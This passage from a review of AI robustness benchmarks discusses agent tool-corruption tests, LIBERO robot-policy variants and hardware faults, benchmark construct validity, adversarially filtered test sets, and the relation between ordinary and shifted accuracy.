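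Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share of its APEX-Agents score, 2.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the largest, 46.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored higher than Kimi-K3 on the changed tasks, 47.0 to 39.0. Xu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and also used it to choose and write the changes. Its loss was small on APEX-Agents but close to average on Toolathlon, so there is no clear sign that this role helped it.

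The most harmful change depended on the tasks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change. On APEX-Agents, several changes were about equally harmful, though false procedures did slightly more harm than the rest.

False tool descriptions hurt Hunyuan-3-High more than missing tools did. Rewriting a tool's description cut the model's success by 21 points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool and 4 for adding one that did not exist. Each figure rests on only about 20 cases. A plausible explanation is that a call to a nonexistent tool fails at once, while a tool with a false description keeps working, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

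Xu and colleagues also read the records of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed a changed version. In 27 of them, the agent's written reasoning did not mention a possible mistake, and it did not mention possible corruption of the input in any of the 30. The most common error was accepting a false value and carrying it through to the final answer. Some of the 30 failures may have been random.

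These results are compatible with the near-perfect scores for faults and formats in the Princeton study, where a tool either reported an error or returned the same information in another form. Agents seem much better at recovering from a problem that produces an error message than at finding one that does not.

Success rates also don't measure how many tokens an agent uses to recover. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per success when tasks were changed. The number of tokens in a typical success barely changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs.

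### LIBERO's simulated robot tasks

Testing a physical robot thousands of times is slow and wears out the machine, so researchers often use a simulator. LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated household tasks for one robot arm at a table or kitchen counter. One task is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. The tasks are divided into four groups of ten, which focus on the locations of objects, the types of objects, the goal, and longer sequences of actions.

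Most of the systems tested on it are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Roboticists call such a system a policy and one attempt at a task an episode. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best open policies succeed in 93 to 98% of episodes.

LIBERO is a weak test of generalisation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that it tests policies on their training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore get a nearly perfect score by memorising one movement for each task.

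Researchers suspected that robot policies were repeating memorized movements, and tried some crude checks. When they replaced the instruction to fetch the salad dressing with "xxx", the robot arm fetched the bottle anyway. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

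The LIBERO-PRO benchmark tests robot policies by changing the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and some success rates fell from over 90% to zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

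### LIBERO-Plus and the ignored instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of three of these policies. The last column shows results for E0.5, a policy from X-Era AI Lab that *E0.5* (2026) evaluated under the same kinds of change.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0 (2025) | UniVLA (2025) | E0.5 (2026) |
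|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 84.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 83.7% |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 98.5% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 90.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 85.6% |

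In the first results, a new camera viewpoint or starting pose lowered performance the most. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal when the viewpoint changed. OpenVLA-OFT, which has one, scored 59.7%, while the same design without it scored 16.8%. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its close-up view of an object stays much the same wherever the main camera is placed.

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop, but OpenVLA-OFT was stable under rewording largely because it ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the policy did about as well as before on the object tasks and much worse only on the longer tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had learned to fetch the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually still fetched the soup.

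By late 2026, scores on LIBERO-Plus had risen considerably, with the policy E0.5 reaching 88.8% overall without training on the benchmark's changes. *E0.5* compares the policy with seven others. All eight scored between 96.6% and 98.9% on the original LIBERO, but their scores on LIBERO-Plus ranged from 52.6% to 88.8%. The changed tasks can therefore still distinguish between policies that the original tasks no longer can.

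Other groups' results fall inside that range. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus. The policy that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynin-Robotics* scored 98.1% on LIBERO and 73.0% on LIBERO-Plus. Neither policy had extra training for the changed tasks.

LIBERO-PRO remains much harder. E0.5 averages 55.4% there, succeeding 94.4% of the time when the instruction is reworded but only 23.1% when objects move and 22.2% when the task changes. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, explain that a policy that replays a memorised movement can still succeed when only the wording or appearance changes, because the object is where it always was. If the object moves or the goal changes, the policy has to aim somewhere else. Their own policy averaged 39.3% with moved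 objects and 37.1% with changed tasks, ahead of four others they compared.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same policy. Wu and colleagues report an average of 24.8% for π0.5 on changed tasks, while *E0.5* reports 1.1%. This gap is larger than most of the differences between policies, and it presumably comes from different trained versions of π0.5 or test settings.

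### LIBERO-RIG's hardware faults

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus mostly change the scene or the task. In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues kept both the same and changed the robot's hardware and setup. The benchmark simulates 11 changes that can happen in a factory or laboratory, such as a bumped camera, drifting calibration or worn rubber pads on the gripper, at five levels of severity. They tested nine policies with 500 episodes for each combination of task group, change and severity, for a total of 881,500 episodes.

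The pooled figures cover the eight policies that could attempt all four groups of tasks. With nothing changed, they succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. Success barely fell at the mildest level of change, to 91.4%, but then dropped to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as the changes became more severe. The margin of error for the middle level, 76.7%, is about 2.3 points either way, which accounts for episodes of the same task tending to have similar results.

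The next table lists all 11 changes. The last two columns compare OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same design but was trained further on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. Each figure is an average over all five levels.

| Hardware change | Mildest to most severe | Does it alter the camera images? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Main camera twisted | 2° to 25° | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
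| Main camera moved around the workspace | 5° to 50° | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Different lens on the main camera | ±2° to ±18° of view | Yes | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera shifted and twisted | 2 to 30 mm, 1° to 15° | Yes | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved and turned | 1 to 15 cm, 2° to 25° | Yes | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Table raised or lowered | 1 to 10 cm | Yes | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | ±5% to ±25% | Only in close-ups | 87.2% | 87.4% |
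| Calibration between camera and arm off | 2° to 25° | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Movements too strong or too weak | ±5% to ±50% | No | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Commands at the wrong rate | 5 to 100 per second, not 20 | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Noise in the arm's reported position | 2 to 50 mm | No | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The extra training raised scores by 5 to 20 points under all three changes to the main camera. It did not help with faults that don't alter the images, such as bad calibration. It also did not help with the wrist camera fault, even though that fault is visible in the images, because the training had never varied the wrist camera. The training seems to have helped almost exclusively with changes similar to those it included. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, but they are closely matched, with almost equal scores when nothing is changed.

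Scores on the original tasks poorly predicted performance under hardware changes. X-VLA had the highest original score, 97.6%, but ranked sixth of the eight policies when Cui and colleagues averaged over those changes. It scored about 30% with a moved or twisted main camera, but 96.8% with bad calibration. One possible explanation for its tolerance of bad calibration is that X-VLA gives the arm a destination, so each new command can correct the remaining error. Most of the other policies specify how far the arm should move from its current position, so a calibration error can build up from step to step. Cui and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data.

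Wrong timing did more damage than Cui and colleagues expected; before the experiment, they had recorded a prediction that the effect would be mild. At the normal 20 commands per second, the arm completes only about 17% of each movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command large movements. At five commands per second, the arm completes about 64% of each movement and overshoots. Pooled success at that rate was 15.3%.

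Noise in the arm's reported position made no difference, apparently because the policies locate the arm from camera images. The noise reached only the policy, while the motors used the true position, so this result does not show that a faulty position sensor is harmless. When Cui and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT's motor controller the same kind of noise, at 2 cm, success fell from 96% to 47%.

A severe change can make a task impossible, and failing an impossible task is not evidence of a weak policy. Cui and colleagues therefore confirmed that at least one of the policies, or a controller that knew about the fault, could succeed under every condition. They also found that an important object was no longer visible to the camera in 5% of the episodes with a changed camera. Blocked views do not explain the largest drops in performance. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% on one group of tasks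 when the camera was moved by 35°, even though everything it needed was in view.

### Checks on real robots

All of LIBERO-RIG's results come from a simulator with one type of arm and one fault at a time. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their severity levels match the drift that real robots undergo. Comparing performance drops in the simulator can show which fault is worse for a policy there, but not how often the policy would fail in a factory.

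Several groups have also tried the policies from these benchmarks on physical robots. *E0.5* reports trials on two robots with three tasks: placing a computer mouse on a pad, packing a charger and clearing rubbish. The changed conditions included unfamiliar chargers, larger amounts and more unusual kinds of rubbish, and new positions for the mouse. Each figure below is the success rate over 30 attempts.

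| Robot | Policy | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerith H1 | E0.5 | 100.0% | 73.3% |
| Zerith H1 | π0.5 | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| AgileX Piper | E0.5 | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| AgileX Piper | π0.5 | 80.0% | 63.3% |

Physical changes lowered success in all four cases, by 17 to 30 points. E0.5 stayed ahead of π0.5, as it did on LIBERO-Plus, but on the Piper under changed conditions it succeeded in only one more of 30 attempts. Wu and colleagues' policy also beat π0.5 both on LIBERO-PRO and on two physical robots, where it completed 40% and 26% more of the steps within tasks, in relative terms.

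It is harder to check whether a drop in simulation matches the size of the drop on a physical robot. Lee and colleagues' policy averaged 78.4% success in four tests on a physical arm from the maker whose arm LIBERO simulates. That is closer to its 73.0% on LIBERO-Plus than to its 98.1% on LIBERO, but this could be a coincidence, since the physical tests did not copy the simulated tasks. A direct check would turn the camera by the same angle in matching simulated and physical tasks and compare the drops in success rate.

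## How can we tell whether a robustness benchmark measures robustness?

Comparing simulated robots with physical ones is a way to check a benchmark's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark's designers want to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly, so they rely on tests. Testers cannot observe robustness directly either. They see accuracy fall on blurred photographs and infer that the model handles blur badly, or even unfamiliar conditions in general.

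A claim about robustness to unfamiliar conditions needs far more support than a claim about robustness to blur, even when both rest on the same score. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a property of how people interpret a score rather than of the test itself. They recommend that researchers state the claim, list the assumptions that connect it to the score, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

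### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmarks for language models make this connection. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 specialists then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a list of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

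Only 16% of the benchmarks, about 71 of them, came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Readers of the rest have to judge whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would produce. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what their designers said they did.

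At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used items partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators, which use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such questions would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. One specialist coded most of the papers alone, and when two coded the same 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It covers benchmarks of every kind, so the rates for robustness benchmarks could differ.

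### Is the changed item still a fair question?

A change to a test item must not alter the correct answer, which is why AdvGLUE filtered its automatic edits so heavily. The item must also stay solvable, which LIBERO-RIG and LAION-C checked by confirming that some system could succeed under the changed conditions. This shows that the task is possible, but not that a system without special training or knowledge should be expected to do it.

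Human results are a better guide to what we can reasonably expect from a model. If people hardly notice a change but it causes a model to fail, the failure is probably not due to a flaw in the item. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human comparison.

Human scores also need careful interpretation, because they may be low when people disagree about the answer. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. A model that has learned to predict the most common label can beat every individual annotator on such items without understanding the language any better. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the items in several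 inference datasets are significantly ambiguous.

### Sensitivity, difficulty and severity

Suppose a model identifies 90% of animals in daytime photographs and 70% in night-time ones. The model may be sensitive to darkness, or the animals in the night-time pictures may be farther away, in which case the drop in accuracy wouldn't measure robustness to darkness.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each picture a confusion score based on how strongly models associate it with each category. Shifted test sets had higher average scores than ordinary ones, and error rates rose with the score, so a larger share of confusing pictures was a major source of the drop in accuracy. But the score comes from models, and a misleading background that people would ignore can confuse them. The score therefore partly measures the models'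 sensitivity to such backgrounds, not just the difficulty of the pictures.

Comparing the same item before and after a change avoids most of this problem. When the test items are new, testers can keep them fixed and vary the training data, as the WILDS team did with wheat fields. They can also compare the model with one that is not given the feature in question. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allows this comparison because each digit's colour usually goes with the right answer in training but not in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports accuracy on the shifted digits for an ordinarily trained model and for one given only grey digits.

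| Training images | Ordinary model | Model that sees only grey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 82.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 3 points |

With more training images, the ordinary model improved by 21 points and the grey model by 11. Colour cannot have contributed to the grey model's gain. A tester who looked only at the ordinary model would have credited all 21 points to better robustness.

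A benchmark can pass all these checks and still test changes that rarely happen. The severity of the changes also matters, because a model that does better under mild damage may do worse under heavy damage, so testing at the wrong level can rank the wrong model first. Testers could set the levels from records of real conditions, such as how far cameras in a factory drift between inspections or how many typing errors customers make. For deliberate attacks, testers have to decide how strong an attacker to assume.

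Good results on synthetic corruptions can also be a poor guide to performance on natural shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, using 29 datasets. The methods work on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used to test them, but do not work well on varied natural shifts.

### Sample size and untested changes

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, one in twenty, but they say detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. That may be too pessimistic, because the standard formula for comparing two models on the same items gives a factor of about ten if their disagreements fall in proportion to their errors. Even so, large tests are expensive. Having ten people label each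 of 500,000 simple items would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

Adding test items does not reduce the variation between training runs. On the WILDS hospital images, accuracy varied so much between runs that a one-point gain from a single run would mean very little.

The hardest requirement is that scores predict behaviour under changes the benchmark does not include. *OoD-Bench* (2022) sorts datasets by which of two kinds of distribution shift dominates, and finds that training methods strong on one kind have limitations on the other. The extra training that made a robot policy better with moved cameras did not help with bad calibration. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects to standard tests that measure success on a single unfamiliar source of data. It also warns that information about the test can leak through weights pretrained on other data.

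One way to check a benchmark's predictive power is to compare its scores with failures that researchers have already documented by other means. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this for question-answering models, comparing their results on shifted datasets with their known shortcuts. Benchmark designers could also withhold one kind of change, rank models on the others, and check whether the ranking holds on the withheld one.

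### Choosing items because a model failed them

Some designers make a benchmark hard by keeping only the items that a reference model gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Bowman and Dahl argue that this rewards models that are "different without being better". Suppose the reference model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, and the benchmark consists of the other 100. The reference model scores zero on the benchmark, so a second model that also gets 900 of the 1,000 items right, but makes some different mistakes, scores higher.

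| Model | Correct out of all 1,000 | Correct out of the 100 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 900 | 0 |
| Improved version that fixes 40 of its mistakes | 940 | 40 |
| Unrelated model with 100 mistakes, 10 of them shared | 900 | 90 |

The unrelated model is no better than the reference model and worse than the improved version, but it scores much higher than both on the selected items. Its other 90 mistakes do not count because the reference model got those items right. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the data the reference model trained on, so that the new model makes different mistakes. The selection can also remove whole skills from the test if the reference model has mastered them.

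Phang, Chen and colleagues measured these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using an automatic filter called AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers, each on a reference model's internal representations of a random part of the training data. It then deletes the test items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats until a round deletes few items. Phang and colleagues filtered four language tests with each of 18 reference models, and scored all 18 models on the filtered tests.

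Before filtering, most models scored 80–90% on MNLI, the inference test from GLUE. After filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about 33%. The ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering. Apart from the weakest models, nearly all fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as they did, and none rose.

Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because models that score between 35% and 45% can easily change places. Noise does not explain the reference models' falls well, since it would have moved some of them up. The filter also favoured disputed items. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and they agreed less on the items that survived stronger filters. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

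People can also write the items, checking whether a model gets each one wrong. In ANLI, an inference test built this way, RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the two rounds written to defeat it, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had too few such datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

This makes comparisons on ImageNet-A between ResNet-50 and unrelated designs suspect, although the final selection by hand should have removed most of the disputed labels. The bias should be weaker in Humanity's First Exam, which chose its seed questions less strictly.

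Phang and colleagues advise against using the reference model to measure how hard the items are. Selecting items with several models would spread the bias, but the filter would still favour disputed items. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. These contests would search for each system's own mistakes, as RobustBench does for image classifiers.

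### Shifted tests that reward shortcuts

Domain generalisation is the ability to handle data from a source that was not in the training set, such as another hospital. Many benchmarks for it are supposed to detect shortcuts, also called spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading benchmarks cannot detect them.

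Their argument starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. If the better models owed their lead to shortcuts that fail on the shifted data, the pattern should weaken or reverse. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes such a shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on such a dataset but may miss untreated patients.

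The numbers below are invented. One model examines the lung and the other looks only for the tube.

| Model | Original hospital | Hospital B, where the tube is right 85% of the time | Hospital C, where the tube is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the lung | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Looks for the tube | 90% | 85% | 30% |

A benchmark based on hospital B would favour the model that looks for the tube, even though its accuracy falls there. One based on hospital C would expose the shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, for a benchmark to do this, the link between the shortcut and the right answer must reverse in the shifted data or become much weaker relative to the noise. When that happens, the strong positive relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data disappears.

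ColoredMNIST can meet this condition by design. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) gives an example in which standard methods stay accurate on two sets of digits where colour points to the right answer, but do badly on a third where it points to the wrong one. When the researchers added another set with reversed colours, accuracy on the worst set came much closer to typical accuracy. Whether a test exposes a shortcut therefore depends on both the training data and the test items.

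Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, another widely used collection. Most still showed accuracy on the line, so by this argument they are misspecified, and only a few were well specified. For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that can abruptly change how features relate to answers.

Accuracy on the line is evidence that a benchmark cannot expose shortcuts, but its absence does not prove that a benchmark can, because noisy labels would also weaken the pattern. A dataset that fails the condition may still be useful. If the next hospital resembles hospital B, its managers learn from the test how accurate the model will be there, but not why.

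In a follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several of these datasets do contain items that expose shortcuts, but that averaging over all items hides them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted items each model got right. They then used a program to search for groups of items on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest group in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

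| Dataset | Shifted items | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 (WILDS) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 (WILDS) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

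The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89 across all the wildlife pictures, but −0.77 on a group of 1,000 of them. Pictures in this group tended to show animals partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest resembled the training data, for example a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining.

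A program that searches for an unusual group of items might find one by luck, just as selecting items by model failure might. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using some models to choose the groups and others to measure the correlation. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified items had a correlation near zero, so item difficulty alone does not explain the result. But the search still picked these pictures based on model results, and a stronger test would use new pictures of animals that are half-hidden or photographed in infrared.

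### Three benchmarks against the checks

The table applies the checks to ImageNet-A, to Brittlebench's edited questions and to LIBERO-RIG's simulated hardware faults.

| Check | ImageNet-A | Brittlebench | LIBERO-RIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer unchanged | Yes: clear, unaltered photographs | Mostly: five faulty edits in 2,400 of the riskiest | Yes: same task and scene |
| Still solvable | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes: a policy or controller succeeded under every condition |
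| People do well | Yes: about 90%, by estimate | Partly tested: three people checked a sample for missing information | Policies and a controller stand in for people |
| Drop reflects sensitivity | No: selection made the pictures hard | Mostly, though answer format may matter | Yes: same tasks with one fault added |
| Realistic severity | Real pictures, but not in realistic proportions | Doubtful: a typing error in up to half the words | Unknown: no match to real drift |
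| Enough items and runs | Yes: 7,500 pictures | Eight source benchmarks, but one run per version | 881,500 episodes, but only 40 tasks |
| Predicts other changes | Partly: CLIP results agreed with ObjectNet but not with ImageNet-R | Doubtful: one model lost 22 points to padding and none to paraphrasing | Doubtful: X-VLA withstood bad calibration but not a moved camera |

For Brittlebench and LIBERO-RIG, the last row compares results for different kinds of change within each benchmark. Even these results predict each other poorly, so a buyer who expects cameras to move should use the result for moved cameras rather than the overall average.

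## Does robustness come with higher accuracy, or is it separate?

Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't predict robustness to another, so a careful tester has to measure each kind separately. Ordinary accuracy takes much less work to measure. If it predicted robustness, developers could concentrate on accuracy and robustness would follow. Some researchers think this is largely true, while others think robustness needs its own tests and methods.

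Part of the disagreement comes from defining robustness in two ways. Perturbed accuracy is the share of changed items a model gets right, while effective robustness is how far that share exceeds what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict. A more accurate model may therefore have higher perturbed accuracy but zero effective robustness.

### Ordinary and shifted accuracy fall on a line

The best evidence that robustness comes with accuracy is from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, on ordinary test images and on shifted ones. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. This stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% covers about the same distance as going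 from 50% to 61%.

On this scale, the points in most of the plots fell almost perfectly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Ordinary test images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same categories | 949 | 0.991 |
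| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Such a line allows fairly precise predictions. For example, a line through Recht and colleagues' results for the best CIFAR-10 model and an older one predicts that a model with 95% ordinary accuracy would get about 88% of the new images right.

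Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. When such a change raised ordinary accuracy, it also raised shifted accuracy, but it did not lift the model above the line, so it added no effective robustness. Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Some models trained on other data did lie above the line. Without any CIFAR-10 training, CLIP was slightly above it on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet models were further above it.

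Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how such lines arise, which treats two categories of image as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift spreads the clouds out or moves them closer together, which affects all classifiers in a similar way. It also pushes them in a random direction, but in so many dimensions a random direction almost never matches the one a classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues prove that the two accuracies then lie close to a line. The proof fails if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the direction.

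### Where the line breaks down

Accuracy on the original images is a weaker predictor of accuracy under some artificial corruptions. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between the two accuracies was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, as their mathematical model predicts.

The relation between accuracy and robustness was weakest on the WILDS tumour images. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

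Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same hospital images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of one network, those with slightly higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals by comparing too narrow a range of models.

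They found some degree of reversal on four of five other datasets, including the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds whose backgrounds can mislead a model. Developers commonly keep whichever version of a model has the highest ordinary accuracy, and on data like these, that means discarding the versions that would do best after the shift.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal, even without a misleading background. Salaudeen and colleagues separated out groups of test items and found that a positive overall trend can also hide a reversal.

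### Consistent answers to easy questions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that language models become robust on a task once they have mastered it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset was IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They tested each question in 24 versions, covering every combination of two wordings, two or four worked examples, three levels of stray characters and two temperature settings. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

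Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where every model was 95–97% accurate, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

High accuracy does not guarantee high consistency. A model with 96% accuracy that gives 24 answers to each of 100 questions gets 96 of the 2,400 answers wrong. If each error fell on a different question, the model would be consistent on only four questions. If the errors fell at random, all 24 answers would be right on about 38% of questions. The observed figures are far higher, so the errors must cluster on a few questions.

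Beating the random figure is not very impressive, though, because that figure is calculated as if all questions were equally hard. Any model that does better on some questions than on others will exceed it.

A bigger limitation is that the 92.4% mostly reflects differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and models were more consistent on the easy questions. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of how two models compare on the same questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. With 100 questions, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they were six points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency.

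Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalysed ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. Across its ten datasets, the correlation between average performance and robustness was 0.91, but the relation could be quite different within a single dataset. On ToRR's financial questions, the weakest of 14 models got 4% right and had the highest robustness score, because failing every version of a question counts as stable.

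The study included no closed models, deliberate attacks or tasks that use tools, and its edits were mild. In most statistical tests, these edits had no significant effect on average accuracy, and the significant effects were very small. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less emphasis on measuring robustness. The evidence supports this suggestion for mild edits to tasks that models already do very well.

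*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that paraphrasing questions changes many individual answers but leaves average accuracy fairly stable. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but both declined in much the same way as the amount of irrelevant text grew. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that required combining several facts and stayed fairly steady on simpler ones.

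### Robustness methods on natural images

If robustness is separate from accuracy, methods designed to improve it should lift models above the line. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 with standard training, 86 with a robustness method (such as training on attacked or distorted pictures), and 30 trained on much more data.

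Most of the robustness methods gave no benefit on natural shifts beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. For example, when the standard models' accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set was plotted against their accuracy on the original, the points formed an almost perfect line, and most models with robustness methods fell on it too. Many earlier papers had reported higher accuracy on a robustness test as evidence of robustness, without checking whether the model was simply more accurate overall.

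Larger and more varied training sets sometimes helped, but not by much. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet test, a model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness. CLIP's results on ImageNet-R later showed that varied data can have a much larger effect.

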